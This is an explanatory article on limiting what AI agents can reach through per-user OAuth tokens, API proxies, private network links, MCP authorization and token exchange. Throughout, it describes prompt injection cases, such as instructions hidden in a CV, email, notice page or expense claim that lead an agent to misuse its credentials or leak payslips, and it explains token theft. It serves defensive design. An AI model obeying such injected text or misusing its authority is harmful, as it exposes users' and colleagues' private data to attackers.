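# Per-user tokens, API proxies and private network links as limits on what an AI agent can access

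## What does an AI agent use to reach other systems?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it read data and take actions. The model itself only produces text. When an agent looks up an order or sends an email, ordinary software makes the request to the service that holds the orders or the mail, and that service usually requires proof that someone has authorized it. What an agent can do therefore depends on the systems people have connected it to and the credentials (passwords, keys, tokens) they have given it. An agent's reach is all the data it can read and all the actions it can take, regardless of what its user asked for.

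What an agent can reach matters because people other than the user can influence its model. An attacker can put instructions in an email, web page or document that the model follows when it reads them. This is called prompt injection, and nobody has a complete defence against it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written in 2026 by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

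### One request, step by step

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing tools to a model and calling them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the software into host, client and server. The host is the application the user sees. It runs a separate MCP client for each MCP server it connects to, and the servers offer the tools. A server can be a process on the user's machine or a remote service. It receives only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host.

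For example, an employee might ask a desktop assistant what a supplier contract in the company's document store says about late delivery. The Agentic AI Foundation also uses the pairing of a desktop assistant and a company's document store to explain MCP.

1. The host sends the question to the model, together with a list of the available tools, what they do and what arguments they take. If a provider runs the model in its own data centre, the question crosses the network here, and the host uses its own credential with that provider.
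2. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that gives the name of a tool and its arguments: here, a document search and the supplier's name. The call contains no credential, and nothing happens until other software carries it out.
3. The MCP client sends the call to the MCP server and attaches an access token, a string that the server accepts as proof that its bearer may make certain requests. This is where the agent's credential comes into use. With a remote server, it is also a network crossing.
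4. The server checks the token and runs the search. If the documents sit in yet another service, the server sends that service a request of its own, over the network again and with a different token.
5. The client receives the contract, and the host adds its text to the model's input. The model then writes an answer or makes another tool call.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can pick and call them without further prompting. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call, but does not require this. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a remote server that follows its rules to check a token on every request, but a server with no authorization still complies with the protocol. A local server takes its credentials from environment settings on the machine where it runs.

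This search involves four parties: the employee who asked, the model that chose the action, the software that held the token and the service that answered. Surapani and colleagues argue that older access-control principles work less well when these parties are separate. The document store receives only the token and the arguments, which don't show whether the employee wanted the search.

### OAuth and access tokens

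MCP's tokens come from OAuth, the standard that lets a user give an application access to a service without sharing a password. The latest published version is *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), but MCP builds on version 2.1, which was still a draft in October 2026. That draft, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), describes problems with sharing passwords. Applications got more access than they needed, and a user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too.

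OAuth has four roles, which the draft illustrates with a bank. The resource owner is a customer who wants a financial management service, the client, to read their transactions. The bank's authorization server checks who the customer is, gets their approval and issues an access token to the client. The bank's resource server holds the transactions and checks the token on each request. In the document search above, the MCP client is the OAuth client and the MCP server is the resource server.

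A token's scope names a class of permitted operations, such as reading files but not changing them. Its audience is the one service the authorization server issued it for, and no other service should accept it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server to reject any token with a different audience and forbids it to pass a client's token on to another service. These rules are why step 4 needed a different token.

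OAuth also lets an application obtain a token on its own behalf rather than a person's. An organisation can run an agent this way through a service account, which belongs to software and often has access to many users' data. The system receiving a request can then identify the software that sent it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this check, called authentication, from authorization, which determines whether the agent may take a particular action for a particular person. A service account can pass authentication repeatedly without anyone checking authorization.

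### Hardy's compiler

The standard account of what can go wrong here is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recalls an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote usage statistics on language features to a file in SYSX, and debugging output to any file the user named. So that it could save the statistics, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

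Hardy shows that the obvious fixes do not work. Barring the compiler from writing outside the user's directory would have stopped people who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Barring it from writing to SYSX would have blocked users with legitimate access to SYSX. Barring it from writing to the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and somebody would have had to update the list for every new one. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen logical operators.

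He concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its licence, and no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for a person who lacks that authority. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces this to four conditions. Let U be a user, D a deputy and (o, r) a privilege, meaning a right r over an object o. D is a confused deputy if U lacks (o, r), D has it, U sends D a request, and D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

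The compiler had ambient authority over SYSX. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system grants the request based on which program made it. Most computer systems work this way, and so do tool calls. The model names a tool and some arguments, and the client attaches whatever token it holds. The request doesn't record whether the user or a sentence in a document prompted the call.

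Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may have access to the object named in it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. MCP mostly works with names. For example, a server may give the model an identifier for a shopping basket to use in later calls. MCP's guidance is that such an identifier "is a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's authorization each time. This check is useful if the caller's token covers one customer's baskets, but every request passes if the token covers all customers' baskets.

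A simpler precaution is to give the deputy fewer permissions. The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer formulated in 1974 (quoted in Seamons, 2017), is that every program and every privileged user should operate with the least privilege the job requires. Under this principle, the compiler would have had permission to write to one statistics file, not a whole directory. That would have protected the billing records, though a user could still have made the compiler overwrite the statistics with debugging output.

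### Why an agent is a deputy of this kind

Sometimes the person who lacks the authority is the agent's own user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the human resources database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. If it runs the query, it is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The fix is to have the agent act with the employee's permissions instead of its own, so that the second of the four conditions is no longer met and the query fails.

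Prompt injection puts an outsider in the position of U. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications and a candidate who hides an instruction to the model in a CV. Databases faced a similar attack for decades, and developers learned to stop it by marking some input as data that the database engine never executes. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive instructions and data as one run of text and predict what comes next. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

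The fix for the salary case does not work when an agent with only its user's permissions reads an email from a stranger. The agent has legitimate access to the user's mailbox and the stranger has none, so all four conditions can still hold. Capabilities also help only in part. In Hardy's compiler, fixed code would have decided which capability went with which output, but in an agent the model decides, and any text in its input can affect the decision. David C calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and advises designers to assume that an attacker may get the equivalent of direct access to every tool the agent can call, and to constrain the agent's actions with safeguards that do not rely on a language model.

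### Three ways to limit reach

A per-user token is an access token that carries some or all of one authenticated user's permissions. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. With a per-user token, the calendar service blocks access to the rest, regardless of what input the model received or what action it chose.

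Token permissions are often coarse. A token that lets an agent send mail usually lets it send mail to anyone. A proxy can be more selective. It is a server that receives the agent's requests, checks or changes them, and forwards those it permits, commonly by consulting an allowlist of permitted destinations or operations and refusing everything else. It could allow mail to colleagues and block the rest. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes some of this filtering easier. An MCP server can have the client copy a chosen argument, such as the region of a database query, into the request header, where a proxy can act on it without parsing the body. A proxy controls only the traffic that goes through it, so the agent must have no other route to outside systems.

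Private network links limit which machines can reach each other. Such a link connects two systems without a publicly reachable address. If a database accepts connections only over a private link, an outsider on the internet cannot contact it, even with a valid token. The link does not check the requests sent over it, so an agent at the permitted end can still send a harmful query.

### Stolen credentials and misused ones

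An attacker can exploit an agent's credential by stealing it or by getting the agent to use it, and different defences apply to each method.

Token theft is the more familiar danger. Ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. Someone who copies a token from a log or a laptop can send requests from their own machine, and those requests look legitimate to the resource server. To limit the damage, authorization servers can issue tokens that expire quickly, and an audience check confines each token to one service. Hardt and colleagues also recommend sender-constrained tokens, which work only if the sender can prove knowledge of a secret. A private link helps too, because the thief's machine is not on the private network.

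In misuse, the attacker manipulates the agent without taking its credential. The agent's own software sends the request from the expected machine, with a current token for the correct service, so every countermeasure in the previous paragraph lets it through. As Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) write in *Delegation Without Trust*, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." They found that MCP's authorization rules give partial protection against the replay of stolen tokens and none by default against this kind of misuse, known as the confused deputy problem. Both work for VotalAI, a company that sells controls of this kind, and they based their findings on reading the specification, not on carrying out attacks. It is hard to see how they could have concluded otherwise, though, because an audience check establishes where a token may go, not why the agent sent it.

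Giving the token fewer permissions or checking the content of each request helps against misuse. Misuse can also lead to theft if the agent can read its own token, for example in a configuration file. An attacker can then manipulate the agent into revealing the token and use it from elsewhere until it expires. Some proxies prevent this by adding the token to each request themselves, so the agent never holds it, but a manipulated agent can still make any request that the proxy will forward.

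## What does a token tied to one user prevent?

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees wants an assistant that answers questions about pay and leave, and a payroll service stores the payslips. Developers could connect the two through a service account that can read every payslip. The model or the application's code then puts an employee number in each request, and the payroll service returns that employee's payslip. The service cannot check whether the number belongs to the person using the assistant, because every request carries the same credential. Alternatively, each employee signs in and the assistant holds a token for that person. The payroll service identifies the employee from the token and returns only what that employee may see.

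*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a list of risks for language model applications published by the software security nonprofit OWASP, describes a design nearly identical to the service account design. In its example, an extension for reading one user's documents connects with an account that can open every user's documents.

Ordinary business software has used broad service accounts for decades. Auth0, a company that sells sign-in and token services, argues that these accounts are a bigger problem for agents. An auditor can read an ordinary program's code to see what it will do with the account, but an agent's actions depend on its model's output at runtime, after the model has processed untrusted text. The credential therefore has to impose the limits that the code used to impose. Auth0 has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument holds wherever the model picks the employee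 number. It is weaker if the application's code takes the number from the employee's sign-in, because an injected instruction then can't change whose payslip the assistant fetches. The credential itself still gives access to every payslip.

| | Service account, model picks the employee | Service account, application code picks the employee | Per-user token, payroll service checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
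| Payslips a manipulated model can read | Everyone's | The signed-in employee's | The signed-in employee's |
| Payslips a bug in the assistant's code can expose | Everyone's | Everyone's | Those of employees whose tokens the assistant holds |
| Payslips a thief can read with one stolen credential | Everyone's | Everyone's | One employee's, until the token expires |

### How the assistant gets the token

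MCP revisions are named by date. In September, WorkOS (2026), which also sells sign-in software, described the 2026-07-28 revision as current. That revision uses OAuth's authorization code flow, most of which was already in earlier revisions. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six refinements to the existing design. The steps below assume that the payroll service is an MCP server and that the assistant has never contacted it.

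1. The assistant discovers where to get a token. It sends the payroll server a request without one, and the server refuses with a 401 status code and the address of a metadata document. The document lists the authorization servers whose tokens the payroll server accepts. The assistant then fetches the authorization server's own metadata, which gives the addresses to use and the features it supports. If the proof key from step 3 is not among those features, Model Context Protocol requires the client to stop.
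2. The assistant identifies itself to the authorization server. An administrator may have registered it in advance. Otherwise its client ID can be a web address, where the authorization server finds a description of the software and decides whether to deal with it.
3. The assistant creates a proof key. It generates a random string *v* and computes the hash *c* = SHA-256(*v*). Anyone can compute *c* from *v*, but nobody can feasibly work backwards. It then opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser, and the request includes *c*, the scopes it wants and a resource indicator, which is the payroll server's address. The assistant keeps *v* to itself.
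4. The employee signs in on that page and consents to the request. The assistant never handles the password. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code and, if it follows MCP's recommendation, its own identifier. The assistant compares this identifier with the one it recorded in step 1 and stops if they differ.
5. The assistant sends the code, *v* and the resource indicator straight to the authorization server. The server computes SHA-256(*v*) and issues an access token only if the result equals *c*.
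6. The assistant repeats its original request with the token in a header. The payroll server checks the token, including its audience, and returns the payslip. Every later request carries the token and goes through the same check.
7. The token expires, and the payroll server answers the next request with another 401. If the authorization server also issued a refresh token in step 5, the assistant can use it to get a new access token without asking the employee again. The refresh token goes only to the authorization server.

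Ordinary software can carry out all seven steps without the model writing any part of the requests.

The proof key protects the code on its way through the browser. Someone who copies the code from a browser history or a server log doesn't have *v*, so the authorization server won't give them a token. The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, requires proof keys for public clients in its security guidance. Public clients are applications, such as desktop assistants, that cannot securely store a secret of their own.

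The identifier check in step 4 guards against an attack that the proof key does not stop. An assistant may use many authorization servers, one of which may be run by an attacker. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the assistant to send that server a code issued by an honest one. According to Model Context Protocol's security guidance, the proof key does not help here because the client sends *v* along with the code. The July 2026 revision began requiring clients to make the check whenever the identifier is present. But it only recommends that authorization servers send the identifier, and a client gets no protection from the check when an honest server leaves it out.

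### One token for one service

The client sends a resource indicator to show the authorization server where it will use the token, so that the server can set the token's audience. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) gives the example of a user who approves access to a calendar and an address book together. The client requests one token for the calendar, then uses the refresh token to request another for the address book. Each token has only the scope that its service needs. If a single token worked at both services, the calendar service could use it to read the user's contacts.

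If an agent connects to a dozen MCP servers from a dozen developers and its tokens have no audience restriction, the least trustworthy server could collect tokens and try them on the others. For services that host many customers at one address, Campbell and colleagues add that the resource indicator should include the part of the address that identifies the customer, because otherwise a token from one customer might work on another's data.

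A resource indicator limits a token to one server only if the client sends it and the authorization server supports it. An MCP client must send the indicator even when the authorization server doesn't support it, and the resulting token may have no particular audience. A payroll server that follows the MCP rules then rejects the token, so the employee gets an error and no data leaks.

It is less certain how many servers follow the rules. WorkOS reports that developers still widely omit both the indicator and the audience check, although MCP has required clients to send the indicator since June 2025. Dissanayaka (2026) considers confusion over audience the most common exploit in production in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*. The problem is older than MCP. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) wrote in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that many organisations had found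 audience restriction too cumbersome to implement.

### What the payroll server reads in the token

OAuth does not prescribe a format for access tokens. Many authorization servers issue JSON Web Tokens, which are signed lists of named values called claims. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci, 2021) standardized the claims for access tokens in this format. In the payroll example, one employee's token could contain the following claims.

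| Claim | Example value | What the payroll server does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The address of the company's authorization server | Rejects the token unless this exactly matches the issuer it expects |
| `aud` (audience) | The address of the payroll server | Rejects the token unless it finds its own identifier here |
| `exp` (expiry) | 1796464800, or 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 | Rejects the token after this time, with a few minutes' allowance for clocks that disagree |
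| `iat` (issued at) | 1796461200, one hour earlier | Can work out the token's age |
| `sub` (subject) | 5ba552d67 | Looks up this employee's records and permissions |
| `client_id` | payroll-assistant | Can log which software sent the request |
| `scope` | payslips:read | Refuses any operation that the scope does not cover |
| `jti` (token ID) | A unique string | Can tell this token from others in its logs |

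The server also checks the signature, using a key that the authorization server publishes. Anyone who holds an unencrypted token, including the assistant, can read its claims. But if someone changes `sub` to another employee's identifier, the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the token.

When an application gets a token on its own behalf, the authorization server may put the application's client ID in `sub` instead of a user's identifier. Bertocci warns against letting developers choose their own client IDs in that case. A malicious developer could choose a powerful user's identifier as the client ID, and a resource server that checked only `sub` would treat the application as that user.

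A valid token limits nothing unless the server's code uses it to decide what the user can access. CopilotKit, a framework for adding agents to applications, warns developers that verifying a token does not by itself keep users who share a deployment to their own conversation threads. Some code must also match threads to users. MCP's guidance lists a related mistake, which is relying on the scopes in a token without any authorization logic on the server. If the payroll server checks the token and then returns whichever payslip the request names, the company has the same problem as with the service account design.

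### Why the model cannot supply the user's identity

Suppose the payslip tool takes the requesting employee's number as an argument. The model fills in that number from its input, which may include an email from someone who wants another employee's payslip. The tool's code could check the number against the signed-in employee's, but every tool would need that check, and a developer who forgot it in one tool could expose other employees' data.

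WorkOS recommends removing the argument that names the user. The application builds the tools afresh for each request and sets the user then, so even a manipulated model has no field in which to name someone else. With a per-user token, the payroll server applies the same rule by taking the employee's identity from the token's `sub` claim and ignoring any other statement of who is asking.

Some requests need to name another person, such as when a manager wants to know how many days of leave a team member has left. The argument then identifies the record and the token identifies the manager, so the payroll server can check whether the manager may see that record. A manipulated model could still retrieve the wrong team member's record, but not the record of someone outside the team.

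Saved work, such as a shopping basket or a half-finished leave application, raises the same issue. An MCP server gives the model an identifier for the work, called a handle, and the model passes it back in later requests, but the handle does not prove who is making the request.

Model Context Protocol recommends storing each item under a key that combines the user ID from the verified token with the handle. For example, the server might save Ana's leave application under "ana:k7f2". If Ben's assistant presents "k7f2", the server takes "ben" from Ben's token, looks for "ben:k7f2" and finds nothing. The guidance also recommends random handles that expire, which are harder to guess. The combined key protects better because it works even when an attacker has the handle, which is a realistic risk because the handle passes through a model's input and output.

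### Expiry, revocation and stolen tokens

MCP recommends that authorization servers issue short-lived access tokens. One hour is a common example of a token lifetime, and Campbell and colleagues use 3,600 seconds in their sample responses. A thief who copies a one-hour token halfway through its lifetime has 30 minutes to use it.

Whether an employee or administrator can cut off access before a token expires depends on how the resource server checks tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways. The server can check a signed token by itself, or it can query the authorization server for the token's current state. Querying makes revocation effective at the next request but requires an extra exchange over the network. A server that checks only the signature and the claims does not detect the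 revocation. If Ana disconnects the assistant at 9:05, a token that expires at 10:00 keeps working on such a server for another 55 minutes, plus any allowance for clock differences. Revoking her refresh token at the same time prevents the assistant from getting a replacement.

Revoking a per-user token also disrupts fewer people. If the company suspects that someone has stolen the service account's credential, it has to disconnect the assistant for all 5,000 employees, which gives administrators a reason to hesitate. If someone steals a per-user token, only one employee has to sign in again. According to MCP's guidance, tokens with very broad scopes cause a similar problem, because revoking one interrupts every task that depends on it.

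Refresh tokens need more care than access tokens because they usually last much longer. For public clients, MCP requires the authorization server to rotate them by issuing a new refresh token each time the client uses the old one, which then stops working. A stolen copy therefore becomes useless once the assistant refreshes its access.

Sender-constrained tokens protect against theft even before they expire, and there are two standard ways to build them.

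Under DPoP, the client creates a public and private key pair, and the authorization server binds the token to the public key. For every request, the client signs a new proof with its private key. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The resource server checks that the signature is valid, that it matches the key bound to the token and that the proof is recent. Someone who has copied only the token cannot produce such a proof.

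In the other method, mutual TLS, the client presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server has bound the token to the client's certificate, for instance by including a hash of the certificate in the token. The resource server refuses the request if the certificate presented doesn't match the one bound to the token.

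MCP's July 2026 revision has clients send ordinary bearer tokens, so developers who want either kind of protection have to arrange it themselves.

Neither method helps when an attacker acts through the client. Fett and colleagues discuss an attacker who manages to run code in a web application. If the browser stores the private key so that no program can export it, the attacker can't steal the key but can have the browser sign new proofs while the application is online. They think there is probably no feasible defence against this at the level where DPoP works, and leave it out of scope.

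An attacker who manipulates an agent doesn't need to run code, because the client signs a proof for every tool call the model makes. DPoP proofs do not cover the request body, which contains the tool's arguments, but covering it would not help because the client would sign the attacker's arguments too. Short token lifetimes do not help much either, because a manipulated agent may need only a few seconds, and its client renews an expired token automatically.

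### What a per-user token does not limit

A token for one user can give as much access as that user has. When a payroll administrator signs in, the token may cover all 5,000 employees. If a hidden instruction in an expense claim manipulates the administrator's assistant, the attacker can reach as many payslips as they could through the service account. The company could give administrators a second, ordinary account for use with the assistant, or request narrower scopes where the payroll service offers them.

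The limit also applies to each employee's assistant separately, not to an attack as a whole. An attacker who hides an instruction on a company-wide notice page may reach every assistant that reads the page. If 400 employees ask their assistants to summarise it, the attacker has 400 chances, each with a different employee's token.

Consent offers little protection against this. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records consent once, when the user grants access, but the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. When Ana agreed to let the assistant read her payslips, it had not yet read the notice page. She won't see another consent prompt as long as each request stays within the scope she approved.

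#### Token vaults

An assistant that works with thousands of people's mail and files must store their tokens. Many developers use a token vault, a service that holds the tokens and releases them when the assistant needs them. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* describes one in AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. When a user signs in, the agent sends that user's token to AgentCore, which verifies it and returns a credential identifying both the agent and the user. The vault stores tokens separately for each pair of agent and user, so an agent working for one user cannot retrieve another user's tokens.

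A vault could also release a user's token without proof that the user is present, requiring only the agent's own credential and a user ID. That one credential would then give access to everyone's accounts, which was the problem with the service account. This may be even worse, since the vault could hold tokens for mail, files and calendars as well as payroll. If the model can influence the user ID, an attacker can too. This weaker arrangement is tempting for tasks that run overnight, when the user isn't there to sign in.

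A shared credential may also remain further back in the system. MCP forbids the payroll server from passing Ana's token to another service, and the server might read its own database through a single account that can see every row. Ana's privacy then depends on the server's code adding her identifier to each query. The shared credential is still better held by the server than by the agent, because the server's code takes the identifier from a verified token, and text in an email cannot change which identifier it uses.

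#### Shared channels

A per-user token limits what the assistant can fetch, but it doesn't control who sees the answer. Suppose Ana mentions the assistant in her team's chat channel and asks why her last payslip was lower than usual. The assistant fetches the payslip with her token and posts the explanation in the channel, where the whole team can read about a deduction she would rather have kept private. The payroll server handled the request correctly, because Ana was entitled to the data and the request came with her token.

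The payslip may also stay in the model's input for the rest of the conversation. If Ben asks about it, the assistant can answer without contacting the payroll server, so no server checks Ben's token. To prevent this, developers can have the assistant reply to Ana privately, or fetch only data that every member of the channel may see. They can also keep a separate conversation for each person, but then the assistant can't follow a discussion between them.

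## Should an agent act as its user or as itself?

In the payslip example, the payroll server returns data based on the user named in the token, and may use the assistant's name only for logging. It could instead give the assistant its own account, or check both names before answering. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be "a blend of the two".

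### The case for each identity

An agent is easiest to set up when it acts as its user, because services already have rules for what each user may do. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that inherits an employee's access to documents, so the company doesn't have to rewrite its access policy for agents. Acting as the user also keeps a person responsible for what the agent does. Descope, which sells identity software, runs a coding agent whose changes GitHub records under the name of the engineer who invoked it, and that engineer remains accountable for them.

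The case for a separate identity is that an agent differs from its user in ways that matter to a service. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a medical portal that an agent enters with a physician's ordinary login. The portal gives the agent the full patient record, including a video it cannot process. The agent makes a recommendation from the text alone, and the physician overlooks its standard caveat about missing information. If the portal had been able to identify the agent and had a record of its limits, it could have prompted a person to review the video. A separate account also lets an administrator give the agent fewer permissions than any of its users have. According to ZITADEL's *AI Agent Identity*, an ordinary service account can serve this purpose as long as no other software shares it.

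In *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, AWS argues for identifying both the user and the agent. If the agent uses only its own identity, every system behind it must trust the agent unconditionally. If it forwards the user's token unchanged, every tool that receives the token becomes a confused deputy.

When a token names both the user and the agent, a service can apply both sets of permissions. It can allow an operation only if the user may perform it, the company allows the agent to perform it, and the token's scope covers it. For example, a payroll administrator may read all 5,000 payslips. If the company lets the assistant read only the signed-in person's payslip, an attacker who manipulates the administrator's assistant gets one payslip instead of 5,000. Someone still has to write the rules for the agent, and those rules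 have no effect on a server that checks only `sub`.

### Logs, revocation and unattended work

| | Agent acts as its user | Agent has its own identity | Token names both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the service's log | The user's | The agent's | Both |
| Stopping the agent but not the user | Revoke the agent's token, if it has a separate one | Disable the agent's account | Refuse tokens that name the agent, for one user or for all |
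| Work with no user present | Requires a stored user credential | Requires only the agent's credential | Requires a stored grant from the user |

If a service's log contains only Ana's name, an investigator cannot tell whether Ana or her assistant deleted a file. Descope gets around this with two more records. Its token service links each grant to an engineer and a run of the agent, and the agent's own log contains the inputs, tool calls and outputs. This works if all the logs survive and someone can match them. A log with only the agent's name doesn't show which of 5,000 employees made the request. Even a log with both names leaves out the reason for an action. Anthropic points out that after a manipulated agent has sent data to an attacker, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

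Revoking an agent's access without cutting off its user depends more on whether the agent has its own credential than on whose name is in it. If an agent uses the user's browser session, stopping the agent means signing the user out. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine that gets a limited token for each session, and revoking that token leaves the user's access intact. Even with a separate credential, an outside service that receives only the user's name may lock the user's account when the agent behaves strangely.

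When Ana leaves the company, disabling her account should also stop any agent that acts as her, but an agent with its own account keeps running until someone remembers to disable it.

Scheduled work is possible under all three arrangements. Auth0 describes an agent that acts under engineers' names without an open browser session. Each engineer connects a GitHub account once, and the agent later gets a token from a vault. It can investigate freely, but a person must approve any change to the code. This arrangement suits a task Ana sets up for herself, but it is a poor fit for a company's weekly payroll check, which would run with all her permissions and fail when she changed jobs. The payroll check is safer under an agent identity with only the necessary permissions, and the log is more accurate because no individual asked for that run. For work that a person did request, a token with both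 names keeps more useful information than either alternative.

### Impersonation and delegation in token exchange

In token exchange, a client gives the authorization server one token and receives another, which can name both the user and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), the 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so its recipient cannot tell the agent from the user, though the token may still have a narrow scope or a short lifetime. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the agent is acting for the user.

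Every exchange request includes a subject token, which represents the person the request is for. A client that wants delegation also sends an actor token, which represents whoever will act for that person. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both. In a JSON Web Token, the `act` claim names the actor.

Suppose Ana asks the company's assistant why her tax deductions have risen. The assistant passes the question to a separate tax agent, which needs her payslip.

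1. Ana signs in, and the assistant receives a token with her as the subject.
2. The assistant sends the authorization server Ana's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token. It names the tax agent as the target and asks for permission to read payslips only.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and whether the assistant may act for Ana. Her token can include a `may_act` claim that names the assistant for this purpose. The server then issues a new token with Ana in `sub` and the assistant in `act`.
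4. The assistant sends this token to the tax agent along with the question.
5. The tax agent makes an exchange of its own. It sends the token it has just received as the subject token, adds its own actor token and names the payroll server as the target.
6. The payroll server checks the resulting token and returns Ana's payslip.

| Claim | Ana's token | Token sent to the tax agent | Token sent to the payroll server |
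|---|---|---|---|
| `aud` | assistant | tax-agent | payroll-server |
| `sub` | ana | ana | ana |
| `act` | None | assistant | tax-agent, with assistant nested inside |
| `scope` | payslips:read leave:write | payslips:read | payslips:read |
| Lifetime | One hour | Five minutes | One minute |

In the last token, the claim is `"act": {"sub": "tax-agent", "act": {"sub": "assistant"}}`. The outer name, `tax-agent`, is the current actor, and the nested name, `assistant`, is an earlier one. Under the standard, the payroll server may base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. So if the company has barred the assistant from payslips, the payroll server cannot reject this token on that ground, and the authorization server would have to refuse the exchange in step 5.

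The exchange also does not tie the new token to the old one. If Ana revokes her token after step 4, the tax agent's token keeps working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation along. Short lifetimes limit the delay, and Jones and colleagues use 60 seconds in one example. They also warn that if an authorization server lets clients exchange tokens without authenticating themselves, someone who stole one token could trade it for others.

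Some companies already run such systems. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* reports that Uber gives agents cryptographic identities, exchanges tokens at every hop, and records the chain from the person to the tool. Okta, which sells an alternative, adds that most enterprises will never have the engineering organisation needed to build this. At AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), Zalando presented an open-source identity broker that supports delegation chains.

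### Token passthrough

The assistant could have avoided both exchanges by sending Ana's original token to the tax agent, which could have forwarded it to the payroll server. In a version of this shortcut called token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a client's token without checking that it was issued for that server, then sends the same token to another service.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids a server from forwarding a client's token to another service, for several reasons. The receiving service may log the request under the wrong identity, because nothing in the token identifies the MCP server that forwarded it. The MCP server may be unable to read a token meant for another service, in which case it cannot tell its clients apart. It may also fail to apply controls, such as rate limits, that depend on the token's audience. Someone with a stolen token could use such a server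 as a relay to take data.

Hiding the client's identity can also undermine consent. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service under a single client ID, so the service cannot tell them apart. Once a user has consented, the service may skip its consent page for the next client, even if that client belongs to an attacker. MCP requires these servers to record which clients each user has approved and to get the user's consent for each new client before contacting the outside service.

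### The three tokens of South and colleagues

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed giving agents verifiable identities through OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that handles sign-in. Their design has three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the one that OpenID Connect already issues at sign-in, and it carries information about the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's capabilities, its limitations and its relationships to other AI systems.
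- The delegation token authorizes that agent to act for that user. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and sets out the permitted scope, when the permission expires and where to check for revocation.

A service checks all three before it grants access. In the medical example, the portal could learn from the agent-ID token that the agent processes only text. The design would also help when two agents deal with each other. In an example from South and colleagues, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer's agent, which needs to verify that the sender represents the hospital.

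The main difference from token exchange is that the user, rather than the authorization server, signs the delegation token. The signature is direct evidence that the user granted the permission, but users need signing keys and software to manage them, which ordinary OAuth does not require. In most later work, the authorization server or a company's identity provider still vouches for the agent.

### Approval through the company's identity provider

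A company's employees sign in to their applications through an identity provider. With Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to MCP, the identity provider also controls which MCP servers each employee's agent may use. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reports that a single sign-in replaces the consent prompt at each server. Carleton's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced on 18 June that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it.

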